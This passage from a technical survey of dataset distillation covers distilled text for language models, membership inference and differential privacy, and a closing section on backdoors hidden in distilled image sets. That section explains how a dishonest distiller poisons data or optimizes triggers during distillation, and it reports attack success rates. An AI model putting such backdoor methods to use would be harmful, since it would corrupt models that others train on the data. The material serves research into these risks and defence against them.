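However, these words may not be what trains the network. In *DiLM*, Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues (2024) distilled three datasets into embeddings for BERT, replaced the embeddings with their nearest words, and trained BERT on the result. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the small sets in the table have five examples per class.

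| Training set | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled embeddings | 89.6% | 81.5% | 75.6% |
| The same, as nearest words | 50.2% | 39.6% | 33.4% |
| Sentences from DiLM | 72.5% | 58.8% | 39.7% |
| Real sentences chosen by clustering | 70.8% | 60.7% | 36.2% |
| Full data | 92.7% | 89.6% | 86.7% |

(The QQP scores are averages of accuracy and F1, a related measure.)

Replacing the vectors with words reduced BERT to chance accuracy. The IMDB lists came from other networks and another embedding table, so they might have kept more useful information, but a suggestive list of words may not explain what the networks learned from the vectors.

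An optimized vector can lie far from the embedding of every word. Suppose the embeddings of "good", "bad" and "table" are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and the optimizer has produced the vector (0.4, 5). The closest word is "table", at a distance of 5.02, but "good" is almost as close, at 5.04. The vector differs from all three words mainly in its second value, and replacing it with the closest word changes that value from 5 to 0.

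Vectors can also hold far more information than words. Choosing one of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens conveys at most about 15 bits. Each of BERT's embeddings has 768 values, which take up 12,288 bits at two bytes each.

The drawback of this capacity is that distilled embeddings work only with models that have the same embedding table. The larger version of BERT uses vectors with 1,024 values, so it can't take in 768-value vectors. RoBERTa, a later model with the same design as BERT, accepts vectors of the right size, but it learned different embeddings for its tokens, and its layers were trained on those. The 2023 study by Maekawa and colleagues lists this as a limitation of the method.

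### Training a language model to write the examples

DiLM, the 2024 method, avoids optimizing text. It optimizes the weights of a language model that writes the text, since those weights are ordinary numbers:

1. Train GPT-2 on the real dataset until it can write new examples of each class.
2. Have it write a batch of examples, and compare the gradient they produce in BERT with the gradient from real examples. Adjust GPT-2 to make the two more similar.
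3. Have the adjusted GPT-2 write 100 times as many examples as needed. Group them into clusters and keep the one at the center of each.

The difficulty is in the second step, because the written text still blocks the gradient. Maekawa and colleagues get around this by weighting each example's loss by the probability p with which GPT-2 writes it:

> synthetic loss = Σᵢ aᵢ · ℓ(xᵢ), where aᵢ = p(xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(xⱼ)

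The probabilities depend smoothly on GPT-2's weights, so gradients can pass through them. The optimizer can then change how likely GPT-2 is to generate a sentence without changing the sentence itself. Suppose one sentence produces the gradient (1, 0), another produces (0, 1), and the real data produce (2, 1). If GPT-2 is equally likely to generate either sentence, their probability-weighted average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which points in a somewhat different direction from (2, 1). If the first sentence becomes twice as likely as the second, the average becomes (0.67, 0.33), which points in the same direction as (2, 1).

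DiLM's sentences are easy to read. One negative example for SST-2 is "is so lousy that you can not enjoy it", and a positive one is "is a wonderous accomplishment of veracity and narrative grace". Some examples look useless, such as a pair in the QQP set that is labeled as having the same meaning but consists of the same question twice.

DiLM's accuracy gains over real sentences were small. With 20 examples per class, it reached 80.3% on SST-2, while real sentences chosen by clustering reached 79.8%. On MNLI the scores were 48.7% and 45.3%, both far below the 86.7% from training on the full data. Gradient matching did make GPT-2's own sentences more useful, raising accuracy on SST-2 from 65.2% to 72.5% with five examples per class. Choosing the final examples by clustering added about as much.

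Distilled text's main advantage over embeddings is that any language model can use it. With 20 examples per class on SST-2, RoBERTa reached 78.1% accuracy and the larger version of BERT reached 83.1% when trained on DiLM's sentences, compared with 73.9% and 80.4% when trained on the chosen real sentences. DiLM's sentences also worked as prompt examples, with no training. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 classified 95.1% of SST-2 correctly with DiLM's examples in its prompt and 93.6% with random real ones.

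### Matching gradients with real tokens

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, did without a separate generator. Their method, GRADMM, optimizes embeddings but pulls them toward real tokens throughout the process, instead of replacing them once at the end. It keeps two versions of the synthetic examples. X consists of free vectors, and Z consists only of embeddings of real tokens. A third quantity, Λ, accumulates the differences between them. Each of 30 rounds has three steps:

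1. Adjust X to reduce the loss below.
2. Go through the text from left to right. At each position, find the 200 tokens that the language model considers most likely after the preceding ones, and set Z to whichever of these is closest to X + Λ/ρ.
3. Add ρ · (X − Z) to Λ, so that the pull grows wherever the two versions still disagree.

> loss = 1 − cos(gradient on X, gradient on real data) + (ρ/2) · ‖X − Z + Λ/ρ‖²

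ρ sets the strength of the pull. Choosing only among likely tokens keeps the text readable. A language model then removes examples that seem to belong to the wrong class, and the method keeps the remaining examples that best match the real gradient.

GRADMM matches gradients only at the pretrained weights and, to save memory, only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that one set of weights is enough because fine-tuning changes a language model little. They prove that if the two gradients differ by at most ε at the start, the weights move by at most δ, and the curvature of both losses is at most β, then during training the gradients differ by at most

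> ε + 2βδ

The one-weight example of gradient matching shows how loose this guarantee can be. The false point (10, 1) matched the real gradient exactly at w = 0, so ε is 0. The loss on that point has curvature 100, so after the weight moves by 1, the bound is 200, while the gradients actually differ by 95. The guarantee is useful only if the loss is nearly flat or training is very short.

The table shows results on SST-2 for Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. It scored 69.6% before fine-tuning and 91.2% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random real examples.

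| Training set | 5 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADMM | 87.0% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Real examples spread over the data | 76.6% | 87.9% | 89.6% |
| Random real examples | 53.6% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| Written by a language model on request | 73.2% | 84.1% | 88.0% |

As with images, distillation helped most when the set was tiny, and by 100 examples it had almost no advantage over randomly chosen real text. These scores aren't comparable with DiLM's, because Phi-1.5 is a much larger model than BERT.

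GRADMM's examples also worked for other models. Twenty of them brought Llama-3.2-1B to 89.4% on SST-2 and OPT-1.3B to 87.0%, about what Phi-1.5 reached. Random real examples did nearly as well for Llama (88.4%) and better for OPT (88.7%). Across the two models and three datasets, GRADMM's examples were best or tied for best in four of the six combinations.

### Distilled text for language models in 2026

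In November 2026, Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, extended GRADMM to data without class labels. Their method, OLGA, needs the texts sorted into groups, which can come from stored metadata or from clustering. It then uses the model's own predictions to describe each group. For every token v and group g, it computes

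> score(v, g) = log(average probability of v as the next token in group g / its average probability in all the data)

If the model gives "boring" a 2% chance of coming next after texts in one group and a 0.5% chance overall, the word's score for that group is log 4, or about 1.4. The 100 highest-scoring tokens serve as a soft label for the group.

They also reran GRADMM. The table shows Phi-1.5's average accuracy on five two-class datasets after each method reduced 50 real examples per class to 5 or 10.

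| Training set | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|
| GRADMM, with class labels | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| OLGA, without class labels | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Best method of choosing real examples | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| Random real examples | 61.1% | 69.0% |
| All available real examples | 85.6% | 85.6% |

With ten examples per class, methods that choose real text already beat OLGA on three of the five datasets. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues therefore recommend using selection first and distillation only for the last stage. Picking 50 of 1,000 examples per class at random and distilling those to five with GRADMM gave 86.0% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for distilling all 1,000 directly, which also took longer.

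OLGA can also update a distilled set as new data arrive, by distilling each new batch and then distilling the result together with the old set. With a memory of five examples per class, this method averaged 73.6% accuracy over the stream, compared with 67.0% for the best method of choosing real examples.

Other methods do not use gradient matching. *TAKE* (2026) describes DaLLME, which clusters the embeddings of real texts and uses a trained model to turn the cluster centers into text. *TAKE* notes that this process does not measure how well the text trains a model for the task.

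Research on distilled text has covered only a small part of what people now use language models for. According to *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, no method up to late 2025 had used a model with more than 1.5 billion weights to make the distilled set. OLGA's experiments a year later still used Phi-1.5 and two-class tasks.

UniDetox, a 2025 method for making language models less toxic, is an exception to the focus on classification. It fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text, then generates text to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the toxic copy does. The review reports that fine-tuning on this text also made larger models less toxic, including LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights.

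### What a readable sentence reveals

A distilled sentence that makes sense can still differ from what a person would write to teach the same task. Some of GRADMM's SST-2 examples fit their labels well, such as "Terribly bad and boring to me as a person who values quality content", which is labeled negative. But one labeled positive includes "I was on the point of wanting to leave the entire time". OLGA produced a negative movie review that describes a teacher giving a "long and boring" lecture and doesn't mention a movie.

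The apparent meaning of the sentences affects how well they train a model. Of 200 examples that GRADMM generated for SST-2, the language model checking them rejected 31 as belonging to the wrong class. Removing those raised Phi-1.5's accuracy from 88.1% to 89.4%. Readability helped more. When Nguyen and colleagues let the method choose any token instead of only likely ones, the examples became lists of unrelated words, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 80.8%. The two sets differed slightly in size (68 and 57 examples), which is unlikely to explain a nine-point drop.

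The unrelated words still raised accuracy by 11 points over the pretrained model. The BERT embeddings had become useless as words, but GRADMM takes the available tokens into account while it optimizes, so even its nonsense can be useful for training. The set trained the model to 88.1% with all 31 misleading examples included, so a person who rejected the set because of them would have misjudged its overall effect.

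DiLM used GPT-2 to write readable movie reviews before and after training it with gradient matching. BERT's accuracy was seven points higher when it was trained on the later reviews than on the earlier ones. A reader cannot tell from a sentence such as "is so lousy that you can not enjoy it" which group it belongs to or how much it will help in training.

Pakdamansavoji and colleagues tried to explain OLGA's sentences by tracing their phrases to real examples. They describe each sentence as a blend of phrases from several real texts. But many of the matching phrases are short and common, such as "is great" or "I can feel", and finding one in a real review doesn't show that the phrase is what trained the model. A better test would be to remove or reword one phrase at a time and retrain, much as Yang and colleagues did with whole images.

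Pretraining makes the sentences harder to interpret. Phi-1.5 could already classify many reviews correctly without any distilled text, and Llama 2 got more than 90% right with only a few random examples in its prompt. A handful of distilled sentences probably teaches such models little about movies or sentiment, and mostly prompts them to use what they learned in pretraining. A reader can tell the task from the sentences, but most of the knowledge behind the accuracy is in the pretrained weights.

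## Whether distilled sets protect the privacy of the original data

Whether a hospital can safely share a distilled set in place of its patients' scans depends on what an outsider could learn about a patient from the set or from a model trained on it. Most of the research concerns only whether an outsider can tell that a particular record was in the original data.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

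Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the data used to train a model or make a distilled set. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) gives the example of a shop that trains a model on its customers' faces. Anyone who learns that a person's face was in the data also learns that the person visited the shop.

Most attacks rely on the fact that a network tends to have a lower loss on images it trained on. The simplest attack counts an image as a member if its loss is below some threshold. A stronger one, the likelihood ratio attack, compares the network's confidence in the image with the confidence of other networks, some trained with that image and some without it. When half the test images are members, researchers often report the result as:

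> advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses − 50%)

Guessing gives an advantage of 0%, and a perfect attack gives 100%.

A low advantage shows only that one particular attack failed. Differential privacy is a guarantee against all attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It applies to a random procedure M that takes a dataset and releases something, such as a model or a distilled set. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs, the procedure must satisfy:

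> P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy, and δ is usually tiny. With ε = 1, an output that has a 10% chance of appearing without a patient's scan can have at most about a 27% chance with it. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the scan was in the original data can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, that limit rises to 99.97%.

The procedure has to be random. If it always produced the same output from the same data, any record that changed the output would be detectable.

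### Why an unrecognizable image can reveal a photograph

Suppose a synthetic image is the average of three photographs, and one pixel has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in them. The average is 0.5. Someone who has the first two photographs and suspects that the third was in the data can check, because without it the average would be 0.3. They can also calculate the missing pixel, since 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.9. Doing this for every pixel recovers the whole photograph, even though the average may not look like any of the three.

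Membership inference is easier than reconstructing a photograph, because the attacker already has the photograph and only needs to detect its effect on the distilled set. That effect can be spread over many pixels, or show up only in the behavior of a model trained on the set.

Averaging over more photographs better protects each one. In an average of 5,000, one photograph changes a pixel by at most 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the difference between neighboring levels in an ordinary image file. But the protection is weaker when there are few similar records. For example, a patient with a rare disease may be one of only two examples in a class.

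### The claim of privacy for free

Dong and colleagues argued that dataset distillation protects privacy as a side effect, without any added noise. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022.

Their theorem concerns distribution matching, which matches the average features of the synthetic images to those of the real images. It assumes that these features are linear functions of the pixels, that the real images don't span the space of possible images, and that the optimization reaches its minimum. Under these assumptions, the synthetic images have exactly the same average as the real images. If they start as random noise, each one ends up as its original noise plus the average real image, apart from a part of the noise that the real data can't affect.

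Removing one of n real photographs therefore moves each synthetic image by an amount proportional to 1/n. If similar images always have similar losses, the total loss on m synthetic images changes by an amount proportional to m/n. To get from losses to trained models, Dong and colleagues assume that training on S produces the weights θ with a probability proportional to

> exp(−Σ ℓ(θ, s)), where the sum is over all synthetic images s

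Let p be the resulting distribution of weights, and q the distribution when one photograph is missing from the original data. The theorem says that

> KL(p ‖ q) = O(m/n)

so the difference between the two distributions is at most some constant times m/n. With 50 synthetic images made from 5,000 photographs, m/n is 1/100. The theorem excludes any photograph that served as the starting point for a synthetic image. Dong and colleagues also give arguments and experiments for extending the result to nonlinear features.

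They then attacked models trained on distilled versions of CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces, classified by gender). The table shows the advantage of the loss-based attack for training sets 1% the size of the original.

| Training set | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 21.0% | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| Distribution matching, starting from photographs | 83.7% | 64.2% | 47.0% |
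| Distribution matching, starting from noise | −0.3% | 1.1% | −0.6% |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that distilled images initialized from photographs clearly leaked information about which examples were in the original data. On FashionMNIST, they leaked more than the photographs themselves did. When the distilled images were initialized from noise, the membership inference attack did no better than guessing. The same was true for gradient matching and the kernel method KIP. The likelihood ratio attack also failed against distribution matching and KIP.

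Dong and colleagues also searched for the real faces most similar to the synthetic ones. The closest matches had similar facial outlines but different details, such as the shape of the eyes. This shows that a person would have trouble matching the synthetic faces to real ones, but the synthetic faces could still contain traces of the original data.

### The reply

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, disputed both the theory and the tests.

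Carlini and colleagues point out that the theorem's assumption about trained weights already implies differential privacy. The assumption is that training draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−total loss), which is a standard privacy technique called the exponential mechanism. If the loss on one record always lies between 0 and 1, changing that record multiplies the exponential by at most e. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 also changes by at most a factor of e, so ε is at most 2. This bound holds even for a model trained directly on the original photographs, without distillation. Under the same assumption, distillation lowers the bound further by reducing each photograph's effect. But Carlini and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and without it the theorem gives no guarantee for the trained model.

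They also consider the linear case too simple to be informative. If the synthetic images start as a large random sample of photographs, their average is already close to that of the full data, so distribution matching hardly changes them. If they start as noise, distribution matching only shifts the noise. Dong and colleagues report that this shifted noise still trained a CIFAR-10 model to about 27% accuracy, presumably because each class has its own average. That is well above chance but far below the 59% from distribution matching with a real network.

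The main problem in the experiments was the comparison with random photographs. Dong and colleagues tested the distilled sets that started as noise on all the original data, but they tested random photographs on only the few in the training set and an equal number left out of it. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test for random photographs on all the data, the advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%. This was not significantly different from the result for distribution matching, which was 1.06% with an uncertainty of 1.20 points.

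A model trained on 1% of the data can expose that 1% completely, but an attacker has to guess about everyone else, and Carlini and colleagues put the highest possible expected advantage at 2%. The corrected result therefore doesn't mean that publishing random photographs is safe. Because the test gives a good score to a method that exposes real photographs, a good score can't show that distillation protects privacy.

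Averages can hide serious leaks in other ways. Dong and colleagues estimated an "empirical" ε from the logarithm of this ratio:

> share of members the attack flags / share of nonmembers it flags

Suppose an attack is always right about 10% of people and flags the others as members at random half the time. It flags 55% of members and 45% of nonmembers, a ratio of 1.22, so the estimate of ε is only 0.2 even though the attack is certain to be right about one person in ten. The highest ratio an attack achieves gives only a lower bound on ε, so it cannot show that ε is small.

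To test a harder case, Carlini and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by a single image, so that the first class had one example in one version and two in the other. They distilled both versions many times with distribution matching, starting from noise, and trained models on the distilled sets. An attacker given one of these models could always tell which version it came from. Few real datasets have a class with only one or two examples, but differential privacy has to hold for such datasets too.

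Carlini and colleagues also compared distribution matching with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits how much each example can affect a training step and adds noise to the step. With the same network and ε = 8, DP-SGD reached 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 59% from distribution matching. An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, and the attack's measured advantage was 2.8%, which they consider within the margin of error. But other researchers had already reached 64% and 66% accuracy with ε = 2, a stronger guarantee that also limited the attack's advantage to less than 0.8%.

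Dong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Sony AI's web page for *Privacy for Free*, which Dong worked on as an intern there, repeats the original claim and doesn't mention the dispute.

### How much distilled sets leak

The dispute did not settle how much ordinary distilled sets leak in practice. Apart from the search for similar faces, both sides attacked only the trained models, although an attacker would often have the distilled images too.

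*A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* argued in 2023 that earlier tests had neglected the size of the distilled set relative to the original. It distilled between 40 and 400 CIFAR-10 photographs per class into ten synthetic images per class, then attacked models trained on the synthetic images. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random photograph that was distilled above a random one that was not (50% for guessing).

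| Photographs per class | Starting point | Gradient matching | Distribution matching | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Noise | 73.7% | 75.1% | 86.5% |
| 40 | Photographs | 76.5% | 77.7% | 98.1% |
| 80 | Noise | 63.4% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| 80 | Photographs | 61.9% | 63.2% | 71.6% |
| 400 | Noise | 52.4% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| 400 | Photographs | 52.5% | 52.9% | 56.3% |

IDC leaked the most about the original data. It is a version of gradient matching that packs four smaller pictures into each synthetic image, so it stores more information in the same space.

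Starting distillation from noise did not prevent leaks when the original dataset was small. With 400 photographs per class, the attack barely beat guessing on average, but some members may have been more exposed than others. Because the distilled sets were always the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the original dataset's size from that of the ratio between distilled and original images. The distinction matters little for a small clinic or a rare disease, where few original images are available.

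The AUC also rose with the number of classes. With 80 photographs per class and distribution matching, it was 49.8% for two classes, 53.3% for five and 63.2% for ten. A model with more classes gives the attacker more output values to work with.

The study also tested robustness and fairness. Distillation reduced accuracy most on classes that a model trained on the full data already found hard. When the researchers altered CIFAR-10 test images to mislead the models, three of the four distillation methods produced models that withstood strong alterations better than one trained on the full data. Trajectory matching did worst. The researchers left it out of the privacy tests because it had failed to distill the small datasets those tests used.

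*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested trajectory matching and four methods derived from it, including Guo and colleagues' difficulty-aligned version. These methods imitate a teacher's training path, so a model trained on the distilled set may end up with weights similar to those of a model trained on the private data.

Chen and colleagues could often tell which method and network had produced a distilled set from the way a model's loss fell while training on it. In most tests, they identified the correct combination out of 20 more than 75% of the time, while guessing would be right 5% of the time.

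They then used the internal features and final output of a model trained on the distilled set to infer whether an image was in the original data. On CIFAR-10, the attack correctly classified 70% to 93% of images as members or nonmembers with 100 synthetic images per class, and 80% to 94% with 1,000. In one of the strongest results, it found 74.8% of members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of nonmembers. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was only 60% to 63% for sets made by ordinary trajectory matching with ten images per class. Sets that trained better models generally leaked more about membership.

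The design of the experiment makes these scores hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues distilled 80% of the training images, then used the undistilled 20% as examples of members when they built the attack. The nonmembers apparently came from a different dataset, which for CIFAR-10 was the similar CINIC-10. The attack may therefore have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart. A better model would have better features for doing that, which could explain why the scores rose with accuracy. Repeating the attack with a model trained on unrelated data would show how much of the score comes from the distilled set.

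The third part of the attack used a diffusion model to try to recreate private images. The 2023 study did not include this step, on the assumption that distillation destroys too much information. In one test, a classifier trained on the real data assigned 94% of the generated images to the intended class, compared with 47% when the diffusion model had no guidance from the distilled set. But Chen and colleagues counted an image as recovered if it was assigned to the right class, whether or not it matched a real photograph, so a realistic new picture of a horse would count. The distilled set helped the diffusion model produce recognizable images of each class, but the experiment doesn't establish that anyone's photograph can be recovered.

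Chen and colleagues suggest that older methods may store less private information, but they didn't test any. Their results also don't cover the SRe2L family or diffusion-based sets. Sets stitched together from real crops reveal original data without any attack, because they contain pieces of the original photographs. If a set includes a teacher's soft labels, the labels may leak memorized data even if the images don't.

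### Adding noise for a formal guarantee

Zheng and Li (2024), in *Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*, agree that the earlier link between distillation and differential privacy was "problematic". They propose two methods with a proven guarantee. In the simpler one, each synthetic image is the average of a random group of real photographs plus random noise, which even a low-end processor can compute. The other, NDPDC, modifies distribution matching:

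1. Pass a random batch of real images from one class through a random network, and shrink any list of features whose length exceeds a fixed limit.
2. Add up the features and add random noise to the sum.
3. Adjust the synthetic images so that their features match the noisy sum, then repeat with new batches and a new network.

Noise can reliably hide a photograph's contribution only if that contribution is limited. If the limit is 1, adding or removing one photograph changes the sum by at most 1, and noise several times that size makes the change hard to detect. Each round that uses the real data reveals a little more about it, so a longer run needs more noise in every round to keep the same ε.

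People can train any number of models on the finished distilled set without weakening the privacy guarantee. This is an advantage over DP-SGD, which protects a particular training run. Researchers could use private distilled sets to try their own architectures or to combine data from several hospitals.

*Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (Zheng, Dasu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dosser, a method that reduces the amount of noise needed. Dosser takes 10,000 noisy measurements of the real data and reuses them for 200,000 optimization steps. It further reduces noise by keeping only the 500 feature dimensions that vary most among generated images. For CIFAR-10, those images come from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that uses none of the privacy budget because it was not trained on the private data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the researchers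 used a fifth of the privacy budget to train a private generator.

The table shows accuracy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The last two rows show the same method without and with a technique that splits and enlarges the synthetic images.

| Method | MNIST, 10 per class | FashionMNIST, 10 | CIFAR-10, 10 | CIFAR-10, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, no guarantee | 97.8% | 84.6% | 52.1% | 60.6% |
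| Private version of KIP | 25.8% | 17.7% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| Private gradient matching | 78.6% | 68.5% | 33.6% | – |
| NDPDC | 93.1% | 77.7% | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Dosser | 95.3% | 81.6% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| Dosser with split images | 96.4% | 80.1% | 50.6% | 52.3% |

Without split images, Zheng and colleagues' private method scores 7.9 points below non-private distribution matching on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, and 11.5 points below with 50. On MNIST the gap is only 2.5 points. They say their method comes within 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, but that figure includes the split images, which the non-private method didn't use.

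Raising ε to 10 brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.0%, and to 61.0% with the split images. At an ε of 10, one record can make an output about 22,000 times more likely. A patient with ten scans in the data has the same weak protection when ε is 1, because the guarantee covers one scan at a time and the ten effects multiply.

Dosser works only with distillation methods that match the features or gradients of randomly initialized networks, and these methods are no longer the most accurate. Zheng and colleagues say that nobody had yet adapted trajectory matching or methods with pretrained teachers to differential privacy. Specialized data such as medical scans are also harder to distill privately, because public generators may not produce similar images and a small dataset may not be enough to train a private generator.

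In 2026, Chen and colleagues suggested adding noise to the teacher's training, the synthetic images or the soft labels. They expected each to reduce the quality of the distilled set but did not measure by how much.

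## Backdoors hidden in distilled sets

A backdoor is a trained-in behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake any sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that contain the trigger and have the label they want the model to give.

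Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker intended. Even a model without a backdoor has a success rate of around 10% on a ten-class task, because it puts some inputs in the attacker's class by mistake. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which has to stay close to that of a model without a backdoor or the victim may notice.

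Someone who uses distilled data has to trust whoever made it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers an attack by a company that distills customers' data as a service or sells distilled sets to people who lack the resources to process the originals. An outsider could also intercept an honest distilled set and pass on an altered copy, or slip poisoned photographs into the data that an honest distiller collects. In each case the victim trains the student model, and the attacker can influence it only through the data.

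### One step that makes a classifier forget a class

Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that their method could also produce malicious data. They changed the goal of the one-step algorithm to:

> find the S and η that minimize the average, over trained classifiers θ₀, of L(θ₀ − η · ∇L(θ₀, S), T′)

T′ is a copy of the real data in which every picture of one class has the label of another. If all trucks in T′ are labeled as ships, the optimizer searches for images that make a good classifier label trucks as ships and still get everything else right.

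Wang and colleagues optimized the images on 2,000 trained classifiers and tested them on 200 others, so the attack didn't require the victim's exact weights. For comparison, they gave classifiers one gradient step on real images with the wrong labels. On MNIST, some versions of this simpler attack changed about as many predictions as the distilled images did, but on CIFAR-10 the distilled images changed many more. Since one step is enough, an attacker would need only brief access to the training data. This is a particular risk for models that keep learning from new data.

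This attack has no trigger and affects all pictures of the chosen class, so measuring the classifier's accuracy on each class would reveal it. A backdoor doesn't show up in such a test unless the test images happen to contain the trigger.

### Poisoning before and during distillation

Liu and colleagues first tried ordinary poisoning on a finished distilled set. Attacks on full datasets often poison 1% of the examples, which is just one image in a distilled set of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate on a model trained on the poisoned set was only 15.2%. They also noted that a person can easily look through 100 images, so a visible trigger would be risky for the attacker.

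They then tried two attacks that a dishonest distiller could carry out. In the first, they added a small fixed patch as a trigger to 1% of the original images, changed the labels of those images, and distilled the data as usual. In the second, they repeatedly adjusted the trigger during distillation as the synthetic images changed.

The table shows attack success rates with ten images per class. The first number in each cell is for poisoning before distillation, and the second is for a trigger optimized during distillation.

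| Method and network | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, AlexNet | 10.3% / 100% | 69.2% / 99.9% | 12.3% / 99.9% | 79.7% / 97.0% |
| Original algorithm, ConvNet | 12.6% / 100% | 10.5% / 100% | 13.6% / 100% | 71.2% / 100% |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 11.8% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% | 9.8% / 81.1% | 33.3% / 69.3% |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 10.2% / 100% | 11.3% / 100% | 9.3% / 98.1% | 43.0% / 100% |

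(STL-10 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has fewer labeled images.)

Poisoning the original data worked well in three of the 16 cases. In 11 others, the attack's success rate stayed below 14%, about what a model without a backdoor would get. Making the trigger part of the distillation raised the rate to at least 97% in 14 cases. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed; for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the original algorithm, it was 64.9% without an attack and 63.5% with the second attack.

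The stronger attack was less effective when gradient matching produced only one image per class, with a success rate between 9% and 28%. With the original algorithm, one image per class was enough for a success rate of at least 99.7%.

How well a backdoor carried over to other architectures depended on the distillation algorithm and the network used to make the set. Sets made by gradient matching with the ConvNet gave a 100% backdoor success rate in AlexNet and VGG11 on all four datasets, while those made with AlexNet gave only 2% to 32% in the ConvNet. Sets from the original distillation algorithm usually carried the backdoor over poorly, but they also trained the other networks badly, often to little better than guessing.

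Liu and colleagues report that nobody could recognize the trigger in the distilled images, although they relied on their own inspection and didn't test other people. A linear model shows how a trigger can go unseen. Suppose the model computes the score a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ is a real measurement and x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and accepts an input if the score is positive. With a = 1 and b = 5, the model behaves normally on clean inputs, but adding the trigger to an input with x₁ = −2 raises its score from −2 to 3, so the model accepts it.

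A distilled set could teach a model these weights with two points, (1, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), both labeled 1.5. Only a = 1 and b = 5 fit both labels. The second value in each point is at most a tenth of the trigger's full strength, so a person would probably mistake it for noise.

### Why some backdoors survive compression

Chung and colleagues explain in mathematical terms why distillation preserves some backdoors and dilutes others. They studied kernel inducing points, where a formula gives the trained model directly. In outline, their analysis limits the model's error on new images that contain the trigger:

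> loss on new triggered images ≤ (conflict loss + projection loss) / p + generalization gap

Here p is the poisoned share of the original data. The lower this loss, the more reliably the backdoor works.

**Conflict loss** is the error that remains when a model trains on the uncompressed poisoned dataset. It is high if the clean and poisoned examples contradict each other. Chung and colleagues describe a dataset in which one part labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and the other does the reverse. If the parts are equally large, the best a model can do is predict 0.5 for every picture, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A distinctive trigger removes most of the conflict because the model can follow one rule when the trigger is present and another when it is absent.

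**Projection loss** is the error that compression adds. It measures how closely a model trained on a small synthetic set can imitate one trained on all the poisoned data. Chung and colleagues compare this to summarizing a 10,000-word article in 100 words, which loses little if the article is simple. A backdoor survives compression if a few synthetic images can encode both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

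**The generalization gap** is the difference between the loss on new triggered images and the loss on triggered images in the original data. It shrinks when triggered images resemble one another, which is why larger triggers tend to work better.

A rare backdoor can be lost in distillation because the error on the poisoned images can be as large as the average error divided by p, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an average error of 0.001 over the whole dataset could come entirely from the poisoned images. The error on those images would then be 0.1, but the distilled set would still look like a good summary of the data.

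Chung and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 into 100 images. The attack success rate in the kernel model rose from 65.7% with the smallest trigger to 100% with one that covered the whole picture, while clean accuracy stayed close to 42%. The 100% rate is easy to reach because an opaque trigger that covers the whole picture makes all the test images identical, so the model only has to learn a label for one image.

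They also tested faint triggers blended into the picture. A plain pattern succeeded 75.9% of the time, and a pattern chosen to reduce conflict loss and projection loss succeeded 100% of the time. On a dataset of traffic signs, the rates were 62.7% and 95.3%. Both patterns covered the picture equally, so the generalization gap can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that conflict loss and projection loss matter, at least in the kernel model.

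When Chung and colleagues trained a ResNet on the distilled sets, the three smallest opaque triggers worked only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with 66% to 98% in the kernel model. The ResNet's clean accuracy was also low, at 23% to 26%. A backdoor can depend on the network used for distillation, as the rest of the distilled set does.

### When distillation filters out poison

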